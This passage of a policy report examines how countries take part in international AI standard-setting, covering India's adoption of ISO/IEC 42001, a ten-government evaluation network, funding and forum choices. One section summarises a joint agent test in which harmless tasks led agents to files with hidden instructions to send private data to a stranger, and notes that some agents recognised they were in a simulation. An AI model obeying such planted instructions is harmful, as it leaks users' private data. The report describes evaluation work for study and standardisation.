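Countries that join a committee are also more likely to adopt its standards, according to the World Bank. This is a correlation, and it may arise because countries join committees whose standards they already intend to use. About half of the standards bodies in low- and middle-income countries said that a main benefit of taking part was learning about standards they might adopt.

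### India's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001

India, a lower-middle-income country, adopted the AI management standard in 2024 and changed almost nothing. In the foreword to *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards states that it approved the text "without deviations". It asks readers to take "International Standard" to mean "Indian Standard" and to use the Indian edition of ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard that the text refers to. That edition is also identical to the international one. The text uses a comma as the decimal marker, where Indian standards use a point. The bureau's online catalogue, *Know your standards*, classifies the adoption as "identical under single numbering" and lists no amendments.

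India's approval of ISO/IEC 42001 was routine. In July 2024 Garg (2024), the head of the electronics and IT department at the Bureau of Indian Standards, requested approval for a batch of standards that included it and a document on snap fasteners for electronic textiles. Garg's *Approval of Draft Indian Standards for Adoption* (2024) listed the AI standard again in August, beside a test for changes of temperature, although the cover of the Indian edition is dated July. India has since continued to adopt standards in this way. The bureau's list of work by its AI committee, LITD 30, has 32 entries, including identical editions of ISO/IEC documents on functional safety and on the life cycle of data.

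Neither the Indian edition nor its catalogue entry gives the cost of adoption. The direct cost was probably small, since the committee only had to review a finished text and add a foreword. Companies that choose to comply pay far more. The World Bank puts the cost of compliance and certification at up to $425,000 per company in low- and middle-income countries, but that figure is for standards in general, and ISO/IEC 42001 may cost much less.

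India, like every national body, had the right to vote on the enquiry draft. Slides by Garg (2024) link LITD 30 to SC 42, so India had a domestic committee that could form a position. The published adoption documents do not record whether or how India voted, but a vote against the draft would not have prevented the adoption.

### Does the sequence suit AI?

India did not move through the World Bank's stages in order. It aligned with ISO/IEC 42001 without adapting it first, and within months its experts were nominated to edit three of the six new SC 42 proposals made in Versailles. Kenya republished international AI texts and drafted its own code in the same year. Neither case refutes the framework, since the World Bank does not expect every sector to follow the same path. But in AI the three stages look more like options that a country can use at the same time.

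ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation choose controls to suit its own risks, so much of the adapting happens inside companies. This is one reason a national body has less need to change the text. In a country like Ethiopia, the shortage of auditors would probably be a bigger obstacle than the wording.

The framework works less well for a country that uses a lot of AI but has no frontier developer. The World Bank's advice to match standards to capacity assumes that the country can reach most of the companies that must comply. It can reach domestic hospitals, banks and software suppliers, but the company that trained the model they use may be in California or Hangzhou. A stricter national standard can change how a local bank uses the model, but it will change how the developer builds the model only if the country's market is large enough or other countries make the same demand. A weaker standard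 would not improve the developer's capacity, which the country was never able to build.

Officials and companies in a country that mainly uses AI can find out how a system performs in local languages, over poor connections or in a crowded clinic, and could write good standards on those subjects. They would find it much harder to write a test that requires access to unreleased models. SC 42's programme also has little for them to align with on the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. The World Bank itself complains of "huge gaps" in standards for AI.

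### Sovereignty and scarce experts

Some argue that following means a loss of sovereignty because other countries control the text. A country that only adopts standards accepts their definitions and priorities, and has to wait for them to make revisions. The World Bank warns that "passive adopters" may be stuck with costly or unsuitable technology and have less freedom to set policy. In AI, a method for measuring data quality could be based on the assumption that large collections of digital text are available, which is true for English but not for many African languages. A country that adopted the method would inherit that assumption even if nobody had intended to exclude it.

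Experts are scarce, and standards work takes up a lot of their time. Regular participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, give it about nine hours a week, and the organisation estimates that a solid understanding of its processes takes 15 to 20 years. A country with a few dozen AI specialists may gain more by having them test systems before public hospitals buy them than by having them write standards. An adopted standard can also fill a gap while a country has no AI rules of its own. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a paper from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, suggests that adopting the standard of that name could help governments without AI rules to develop them.

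Rich countries make the same calculation, as Australia's quick adoption shows. But they more often follow by choice, because they can more easily afford to send people when a text matters to them.

How much control a country gives up depends largely on how it adopts a standard. India can amend or withdraw its edition of ISO/IEC 42001 at any time, and the standard is voluntary. A country gives up much more if its law requires the latest edition of a foreign text. A government cannot free its exporters from foreign buyers' demands by refusing to adopt a standard, but adopting it may at least make compliance easier.

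A country that adopts standards written by others needs fewer experts, but it still needs enough to judge what it adopts. They have to read the draft, notice any assumption that does not hold in their country and explain the problem in technical terms before the vote. In the World Bank's survey, the median standards body from a low-income country sent one delegate to ISO plenaries in 2024, across all the subjects ISO covers. A country in that position is poorly placed to judge whether an AI standard is good.

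## Supplying expertise or money without leading

A government that does not run a committee can still supply experts or pay for others to take part. The AI safety institutes are the best-organised suppliers of expertise in AI. They have no vote in ISO or IEC, but ten governments now pool the institutes' work in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

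### Joint tests by ten governments

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were and still are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, records that the United States was the first chair. The members agreed to work together on research, on how to test and interpret the results, and on including other countries.

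They published the results of three joint testing exercises within eight months.

| Exercise | Leaders | Subject | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: general academic knowledge, claims that a supplied text does not support, multilingual ability | Several |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Safeguards in conversation | Nine examined in detail, from Cantonese to Telugu |
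| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) | Agents | English and eight others in the leaks and fraud strand |

The first exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results, so two institutes could test the same model and report different scores.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a file reader to carry out tasks. In the strand on leaks and fraud, testers gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages to two models, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest were vague or less obviously risky, so that a careless agent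 might, for example, post a password by accident.

To pass, an agent had to refuse the malicious tasks, avoid acting on the hidden instructions, and either complete the vague tasks safely or ask for clarification. Human annotators and two other models judged each attempt.

The larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14 to 35 percent. The judging models disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 percent of tasks and were usually more lenient. They disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a country that relied on a model to score tests in those languages would get the least reliable results.

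These pass rates reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate its tools on a vague one. About 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English ended in some execution failure. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, translation errors broke some of the tools, and a few agents recognised that they were in a simulation. For reasons like these, Seah and colleagues emphasise their method over their results, and the exercise is more useful as a guide to testing agents than as a measure of either model's safety.

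Singapore ran the tests on its own software, Moonshot, wrote the guides for annotators and led the analysis. The UK led the cybersecurity strand, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran that strand's evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The other members mainly supplied expertise. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's annotations in English, and institutes translated and annotated the tasks in other languages. South Korea also found that larger models usually passed more often, and that changing a setting that controls randomness made no significant difference.

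Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. The tasks made up only about 6 percent of the set, but through them Kenya influenced what the other members tested without leading the exercise.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each member's role. The study found no later published exercise. Its count of 29 roles implies that all ten members took part in the second exercise, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the full account of that exercise, lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

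### From principles to guidance

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The following February the Network published eight points of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

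- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work;
- suit the test conditions to the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or to imitate ordinary use;
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
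- state uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

None of these eight principles sets a pass mark or names an ability that evaluators must test, so an evaluator could follow them all without checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

The members also listed five open questions: whether every evaluation needs a "risk model" (an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm), how flexible report templates should be, what evaluators should test first, what they should disclose, and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

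Individual members then wrote papers on the last three questions, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. France advised evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision a test will inform, and to run light tests before deeper ones. Canada argued for openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards. Singapore recommended realistic test environments and scoring by a mix of rules, models and people. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the EU AI Office's safety unit as another contributor to the series.

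In July 2026, 20 months after its launch, the Network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document (NAAIMES 2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models for governments and businesses. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities, and run and record tests.

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers only automated evaluation, in which nobody scores individual answers by hand and a language model often does the scoring. A year earlier, scoring by language models had often disagreed with human judges. The guidance could make automated scoring more consistent, but the scores could still be wrong, especially in the languages where the judging models did worst.

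The UK coordinated the work, but the guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and hosted the San Diego meeting, wrote the draft of that document. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, says the draft has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance follows much the same order. NIST (2026) had already claimed in February that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

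The United States had given up any coordinating role and missed the third exercise, but it supplied the text the others worked from, so in effect it led on this document. NIST did invite public comments on its draft of that text, so outsiders could criticise it, but the comments went to an agency that openly promises to advocate for US interests in the Network.

### The path to a formal standard

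The Network's guidance could become a de facto standard if enough evaluators use it, or if governments ask for it when they hire testers. To become a formal standard, it would also have to get through SC 42.

The national standards body of any member country could submit the guidance as a first draft. So could the European Commission, which belongs to the Network through its AI Office and has category A liaison status with SC 42. The committee already has a joint group on testing and is developing a series of testing standards, so the proposal would fit its existing work. If the members preferred not to redraft the text, they could try the new adoption process for outside documents.

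The first obstacle is that the institutes do not control their countries' votes. The British and American institutes would have to persuade BSI and ANSI, respectively. Nine countries belong to the Network in their own right. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted on a new project, nine approvals would leave it 24 short of the number it needs.

Timing is also a problem. The Network moved from conversations to agents in five months, while an ISO project can take three years to reach approval. A standard on basic procedure could remain useful that long, but one that specified particular tasks or tools would probably be out of date when it appeared.

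The most dangerous subjects are the hardest to standardise because anyone can obtain a formal standard, and Canada's paper advises evaluators to withhold cyber datasets and successful methods of defeating safeguards. SC 42 could therefore publish rules for running and reporting a weapons test without publishing the test. Two laboratories could then follow the same standard but use secret tests of very different difficulty.

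Testers also need access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute cannot compel companies to provide one. A minister acknowledged the risk of relying on "someone else's technology" in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The Network's members have so far announced more guidance, particularly on agents, but no submission to SC 42. Political pledges may create demand for such guidance sooner than a committee could act. In November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's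 *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories will need test methods, and the Network already has some. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

### Three models of cooperation

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper written before the Network launched, proposed three ways for institutes to work on standards. The paper rated each one on how quickly it could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept its results, and how much technical expertise it would bring together.

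| Model | Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seoul Declaration signatories | Ten countries, mostly rich US allies, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| 2. United States and China | The two countries, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
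| 3. Globally inclusive | SC 42's members, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (explaining how a model produces its outputs) |

The models can operate side by side. In model 1, institutes would set common standards for themselves, and other countries might copy those standards, which the paper calls "the AISI effect". The institutes could later submit the results to SC 42. In model 3, an institute would advise its national standards body, and one of its staff might be nominated to a working group. The paper presents such advice as a possible way to limit companies' influence on national positions.

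Model 1 is closest to what has happened. The Network's membership differs slightly from the paper's list, since it includes Kenya and represents Germany and Italy only through the EU. Its output differs more. In the paper's version, the institutes would need wider mandates to agree on matters such as safety thresholds, whereas the Network has published voluntary advice on method. Model 2 has produced no joint standard, and China is not in the Network. The committee in model 3 has grown from 39 participating members in August 2024, the date of the paper's count, to 49, but the institutes have no collective role in it.

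The ratings were the paper's own judgements, and some now look doubtful. The Network took 20 months to complete its first guidance, even though it started from an American draft. That is faster than the roughly 37 months SC 42 needed for ISO/IEC 42005, but the Network did not have to win a formal ballot of 49 countries. "Low" is a harsh rating for the expertise of a committee with more than 800 experts, many of whom know far more about management systems and audits than institute staff do. The rating is fairer for tests of frontier models, on which SC 42 has done very little.

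### Agreements between pairs of governments

Some members of the Network also work in pairs. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, first announced in May 2024, the British institute promised to share its priority access to a national computing resource with its Canadian counterpart for their joint research. Britain, which already had an established institute, thus offered support in kind to Canada, which was still setting its own up.

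The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026 and put security standards first among its three areas of work. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will develop "interoperable" standards, which should let each country recognise security practices that meet the other's standards. They will also look for subjects on which to pursue common international standards. The two governments plan to share more information, partly through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

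The announcement contains no deadline or budget and mentions no standards body. Two governments can agree on a draft more easily than ten, but their countries would have only two votes in SC 42. The partnership is more likely to matter if it produces a good first draft for a committee to work from.

The UK also has similar agreements with Germany and Australia. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports that the two countries also plan joint work on international standards, which gives Germany a direct link to the British institute even though it is outside the Network. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), on the pact signed in May 2026, describes the Network and such partnerships as two channels for sharing the same best practice. Because Britain is party to all three agreements, its methods may reach more countries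 than those of any single partner.

### Individuals who know the rules

A government that supplies experts cannot be sure that anyone will listen to them. For *Who influences standardisation processes?* (2025), Ingvarson joined Swedish, European and international groups on risk management and related subjects as a working member, and told the other members that he was also studying them. Between September 2020 and December 2023 he observed almost a hundred activities, all online, over about three hundred hours.

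He found that experienced members had a large advantage because many others did not know the rules. Someone could close a discussion by claiming that another committee had already covered the subject, even when this was not entirely true. Members who volunteered to draft text or join subgroups gained influence between meetings. A sound proposal could win early support and still fail later because nobody was present to argue for it.

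Ingvarson also counted spoken and chat contributions in an ISO group that was considering whether to revise the risk-management standard ISO 31000. He recorded 1,784 contributions from 49 members over 38 meetings, leaving out the convenor, the secretary and himself. The five most active members made 46 percent of the contributions, and the top ten made 72 percent. Fluent English speakers were 75 percent of the members but made 91 percent of the contributions. They averaged 2.4 per meeting, compared with 1.0 for the others, a statistically significant difference. The gaps between men and women, and between members from countries with and without English as an official language, were not significant.

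Ingvarson's count relies on his own judgment of each member's English, and someone who speaks often may not change the text. Half the members came from Canada or the United States, and a group on AI could behave differently. But SC 42 also works in English under the ISO and IEC rules, and about half the people at its plenaries attend online, so there is reason to expect similar problems there.

For a country that supplies experts but holds no posts, whom it sends may therefore matter more than how many. One fluent expert who attends for years can have more effect than several who come once. These experts also face little accountability. They do not represent their country, and Ingvarson found no formal test of competence beyond nomination by a national body. The committees also did not evaluate chairs after appointing them. A member who persuades a working group to include a weak idea in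 a draft may not have to answer for it until national bodies comment and vote.

### Paying for other people's participation

Money can allow more people to take part in standard-setting. An organisation that runs a secretariat, as ANSI does for SC 42, also gains a leadership post, but one that pays for travel, training or research usually does not.

ISO supports poorer members through its Action Plan for developing countries, a programme of training and technical assistance. Mujica and Gill, in *The global economy runs on standards*, explain that DEVCO, ISO's committee on developing-country matters, designs and oversees the plan. Mujica heads ISO and Gill is the World Bank's chief economist, so neither is a disinterested judge of it. The ITU has a comparable programme, Bridging the Standardization Gap, which offers travel fellowships for meetings and trains delegates to write and present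 proposals.

Neither scheme gives its funder a say in how the recipients vote. The greater risk is that the money achieves little. Ingvarson's findings suggest that newcomers need time to learn the jargon and procedures before they have much effect, and a single funded trip is too short for that. Paying for the same person to attend for several years would reach fewer people but might influence more texts.

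The EU has funded European experts through StandICT.eu, which awards grants for work in international committees on digital technology, including AI. The EU has no vote in ISO or IEC, and its member states' national bodies nominate the experts, but it can influence which committees Europeans attend by choosing which subjects to fund. This is a mild form of agenda-setting, and it is easier to justify if the EU publishes the subjects and who receives the grants.

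### The Network's research money

When the Network began, governments and private funders announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video that AI generates. NIST's fact sheet gives these pledges:

| Funder | Pledge in US dollars |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | 3.8 million in one fiscal year |
| Knight Foundation | 3 million |
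| South Korea | 1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | 1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 million |
| Omidyar Network | 250,000 |

The pledges total about $11.3 million if only one year of South Korea's and Australia's funding is counted. Counting all four years of South Korea's pledge raises the total to about $16.7 million and makes South Korea the largest funder. The American share came from USAID and was for safe and responsible AI in its partner countries generally, with research on synthetic content only one part of that. The US government closed USAID in July 2025, before the 2025 fiscal year ended.

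The funders kept their money separate. South Korea planned to spend its share through its own institute and Australia through its own science agency, so each kept control of its projects. The funders shared subjects under the Network's research agenda but had no power over one another's budgets.

Paying does not seem to have determined who wrote that agenda. Australia and Canada led the version that the Network published in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia was a funder, but Canada was not on the list of pledges. South Korea, which made the largest commitment over time, did not lead it.

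The AI Safety Fund raises a different concern because frontier developers helped create it, along with philanthropic partners. It is independently administered and supplied only about 9 percent of the first-year total. Still, it chose to concentrate on safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of AI systems, and developers have a commercial interest in the findings. A funder can influence a future standard without attending any meetings, because its funding choices affect which questions have good evidence when drafting begins.

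### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report separates who pays, who advises and who writes more clearly than most standards work does. It reviews scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, but it is not a standard and makes no policy recommendations. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025.

| Task | Who did it |
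|---|---|
| Commissioning and funding | UK government |
| Hosting the secretariat | The UK's AI institute |
| Nominating the advisory panel | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations |
| Controlling the text | The chair, Yoshua Bengio of Canada, and independent writers |

The panel members could comment on drafts but had no veto, and the writers had full discretion over the content. A country could therefore supply an expert without being responsible for the conclusions. In ISO and IEC, by contrast, national bodies can vote a draft down.

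The British government made important choices before the writing began, though it did not control the wording. It selected the chair, and its institute housed the staff who organised the work. A different chair might have recruited other writers or given more space to other risks. Because the names of the writers and panel members are published, readers can check for an obvious imbalance, but they cannot know what a different team would have written. The nominating governments can criticise an edition or withdraw their experts, but the UK has more leverage because it can decline to pay for the next one.

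## Why a jurisdiction takes one role and one forum over another

The five main explanations for a country's role in standard-setting are the size of its economy, its strength in the industry concerned, the fit between its own institutions and the international body, its domestic law, and its rivalries. They overlap, because a country with a large economy usually has large industries and often has rivals. But they lead to different predictions, and what countries have done in AI contradicts some of them.

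### Five explanations

A large economy can pay for more experts, and foreign companies want to sell there whatever its rules are. If economic size determines how many posts a country holds, the United States and China should hold the most, and a country should gain posts as its economy grows.

One explanation for how much a country takes part is the strength of its industry. Most of the experts who write standards work for companies, which pay their wages and travel and want standards that suit their products. A country with a strong industry in the subject should therefore take part more than an equally rich country without one.

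*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, argues that a country's influence depends on how well its domestic institutions fit the international ones. In most European countries, a single national body gathers companies' views for ISO and the IEC and tells them about coming projects. In the United States, more than 200 private organisations write standards, and ANSI accredits them without controlling them. An American company may therefore hear about an international project late and have nobody to represent its views. Their surveys of companies supported this account, as did the case of financial reporting, where the positions were reversed. The United States had one national standard-setter, European countries had many, and the Americans had more influence.

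Domestic law can give a government a reason to lead. If a law leaves its details to standards, as the EU's AI Act does, the government needs suitable texts by a deadline, whereas a government without such a law can wait.

Under the last explanation, countries seek posts partly to keep rivals out of them.

| Explanation | Prediction about roles | Prediction about forums |
|---|---|---|
| Economic size | The largest economies hold the most posts | They prefer forums where size counts for more than votes |
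| Industry strength | Countries strong in the subject lead | They prefer forums that give their companies a say |
| Institutional fit | Countries with one well-organised national body lead in ISO and the IEC | Each prefers forums that resemble its own institutions |
| Domestic law | Countries whose laws rely on standards lead | They prefer forums whose texts a law can cite |
| Rivalry | Rivals compete for posts and oppose each other's projects | Each avoids forums that the other dominates |

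The predictions about forums extend the same reasoning beyond its sources. Büthe and Mattli, for example, wrote about influence inside international bodies, not about the choice between them.

### Evidence from electrical standards

The IEC has a much longer record than any AI committee. *Governance and Inclusiveness of International Standard-Setting* (Alshadafan, 2023), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, combines interviews with two decades of data on participation in the IEC, including how often countries voted, how often they voted against a proposal, which committees they joined and which secretariats they held.

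Alshadafan found that a country's capability in electrotechnology affects its participation, which economic power alone does not explain. Bargaining between powerful countries still mattered. A few emerging economies were participating more, and China participated as much as the most active members, but most participants from poorer countries remained marginal.

A country can catch up in memberships and votes long before it catches up in leadership posts. China, for example, still ran far fewer IEC secretariats than Germany in 2024. One likely reason is that a national body that runs a secretariat well seldom loses it. None of the five explanations accounts for this early-mover advantage.

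Alshadafan's finding is compatible with Büthe and Mattli's argument because industrial capability affects whether a country sends people at all, while domestic institutions affect whether those people arrive early and with an agreed position.

How the finding applies to AI depends on which capability is measured. Neither economic size nor strength in frontier AI would have predicted who held the editorships that SC 42 renewed in October 2024. The United States and China account for roughly two-fifths of the world economy and build nearly all of the most capable models, but they held a third as many of those editorships as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

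A narrower idea of capability better matches the pattern of who leads. Most of SC 42's work concerns terminology, data quality and management systems, and Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom have many people with long experience of industrial quality and safety standards. Testing a frontier model takes different skills, as well as access to the model, and the American and British institutes have led much of that work. But anyone who chooses the measure of capability after seeing who leads can make this explanation fit every case. A fair test would choose the measures first, such as the number of accredited auditors for management standards and the number of model-testing staff for evaluation methods.

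### When rivals cooperate

American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, explains the difference with three variables:

- the actors that make up an organisation's membership, such as technical experts or governments;
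- the issues that the organisation works on;
- the "games" its members play, meaning the pattern of gains and losses that each of them faces.

Suppose two countries each have a draft standard on how to document an AI model. If both adopt the first country's draft, the first gains 3 and the second gains 2. If both adopt the second country's draft, the gains are reversed. If each keeps its own, each gains 1. The two will argue over whose draft to use, but both gain more from sharing either one than from keeping separate ones.

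If the first country's home market is so large that it gains 4 by keeping its own rules, it no longer has a reason to agree to either text. A government that expects global rules to hold back its leading companies may see itself in that position, even though its engineers benefit from common terms and test formats.

Von Ingersleben-Seip describes the supporting evidence as preliminary. The main comparison is between experts who discuss technical matters in one kind of organisation and governments that discuss ethics in another. Because all three variables change at once, the comparison cannot show which has the greatest effect.

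One project from SC 42's Versailles meeting, a template for documenting ethical issues, brought an ethical subject into a technical committee, and neither the United States nor China objected. The subject did not prevent cooperation in this case, but a template requires much less agreement than a rule about what is right.

A working group with an American convenor backed the project for a standard for describing machine-learning models, but the American national body then opposed it. The issue was the same at both stages, so the positions probably differed because the actors changed from individual experts to national bodies.

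### Seven countries

The seven countries below differ widely in size, wealth and AI industry. The SC 42 posts come from the 2024 lists, plus any later terms SC 42 had already decided.

| Country | SC 42 | The Network | Signed the Call for Control at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chair, secretariat and one main working group | First chair, wrote the draft behind the first guidance | No |
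| China | One main working group | Not a member | No |
| United Kingdom | Joint group on testing | Coordinator | No |
| Japan | One main working group, joint group on health | Co-led one exercise | No |
| Singapore | None of the listed posts | Led or co-led all three exercises | Yes |
| India | Two editorships, nominees for three new projects | Not a member | No |
| Kenya | None of the listed posts | Wrote ten test tasks | Yes |

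The United States cites rivalry as a reason for its role. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, says that international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. At home, it calls for NIST to bring companies and researchers together to speed up national AI standards in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture.

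NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the same three aims for the American institute's work in the Network, and says the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests". In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also told the institute to help industry develop voluntary standards. The United States has no federal law that depends on SC 42's texts, so needing standards to complete a law cannot explain why it holds the committee's chair and secretariat. Its industry is a better explanation, since American companies sell AI nearly everywhere and gain from common terms.

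Rivalry is harder to test as an explanation for American choices, because it could lead the United States either to leave a committee in which China is active or to stay and oppose Chinese proposals.

China's growing number of posts fits its growing economy and research output, a pattern Barrett found for ISO and the IEC generally. China gives a different reason. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's plan for global AI governance, published at the same time, calls for dialogue among national standards authorities through the international standards organisations. This approach serves China as well as poorer countries, because China has a vote and experts in those organisations but no seat in the Network.

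The United Kingdom has a smaller economy than either but coordinates the Network. Its government set up a well-staffed AI institute early, so it has more to offer on model testing than its size suggests. It tends to prefer technical work to broad declarations. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the UK refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. The United States also refused, for a different reason. Its vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that over-regulation could hold the industry back. China, France and India signed, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

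Japan's posts in SC 42 fit Büthe and Mattli's argument reasonably well, because a single national committee represents the country in ISO and the IEC. In November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchange between countries on risk assessment and offered the expertise of Japan's AI institute, but said that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews (2026). Sharing methods while keeping separate laws would let Japan influence how other countries test models without accepting their rules.

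Singapore is the clearest example of a role that economic size does not explain. It helped to lead every joint exercise that the Network has published. It has no developer comparable to OpenAI or DeepSeek, so strength in frontier AI does not explain its role either. It did have a government team that could run tests across many languages, and that team stood out in a forum of only ten members.

India is harder to classify because it both follows and leads in AI standards. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the world needed common standards to build trust, and that governance also meant access to AI for everyone, especially in the Global South. That could explain why India, which had helped organise the summit, signed its statement. It does not explain why India stayed outside the Network, even though NIST expected the Network's discussions to continue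 at India's own AI summit in February 2026.

Kenya mostly follows, as one would expect from its income. But it helped write the Network's tests of fraud and is one of the Network's ten members, while much larger economies are not. A country that follows in most fields can still supply expertise on a problem it knows well. President William Ruto's signature on the Call for Control suggests another motive, because the document calls for countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.

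### Technical committee, UN body or club

A government that wants common rules can also choose where to seek them, which political scientists call forum shopping. A technical committee such as SC 42 produces detailed texts that governments can use in laws and trade rules, but it is slow and gives each national body one vote. A UN body includes nearly every state, so its decisions are easier to accept, but agreement is harder to reach. A group of willing states can agree within weeks, but only on what its members already want, and it has little influence over non-members.

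Governments tried both UN discussions and clubs in the second half of 2026.

| | UN Global Dialogue | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Who could join or signed | Open to all UN members | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries, ten companies, four civil society organisations |
| Role of companies | May join discussions | None signed | Signed alongside governments |
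| Product | Discussion and a summary | Three requests | Shared pledges |
| Position on a new body | No power to create one | Explore an international institution | Study a mechanism for cooperation |

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which covers civilian AI, and chose Geneva for its first meeting. The founding resolution provides for discussion and a summary by the co-chairs, but does not provide for drafting standards. A small country can therefore raise its concerns with every other government there, but it still has to go to SC 42 or a similar body if it wants a standard that organizations can be audited against.

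The same General Assembly resolution also set up a scientific panel on AI, which published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and the Call for Control, and encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

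### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control at the UN in New York. Støre said warnings from AI companies had prompted it and compared the international body they proposed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

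The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

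The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders but 20 countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and the European Commission is not a country. Five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission's president.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent at launch, and that the text names no technical thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime.

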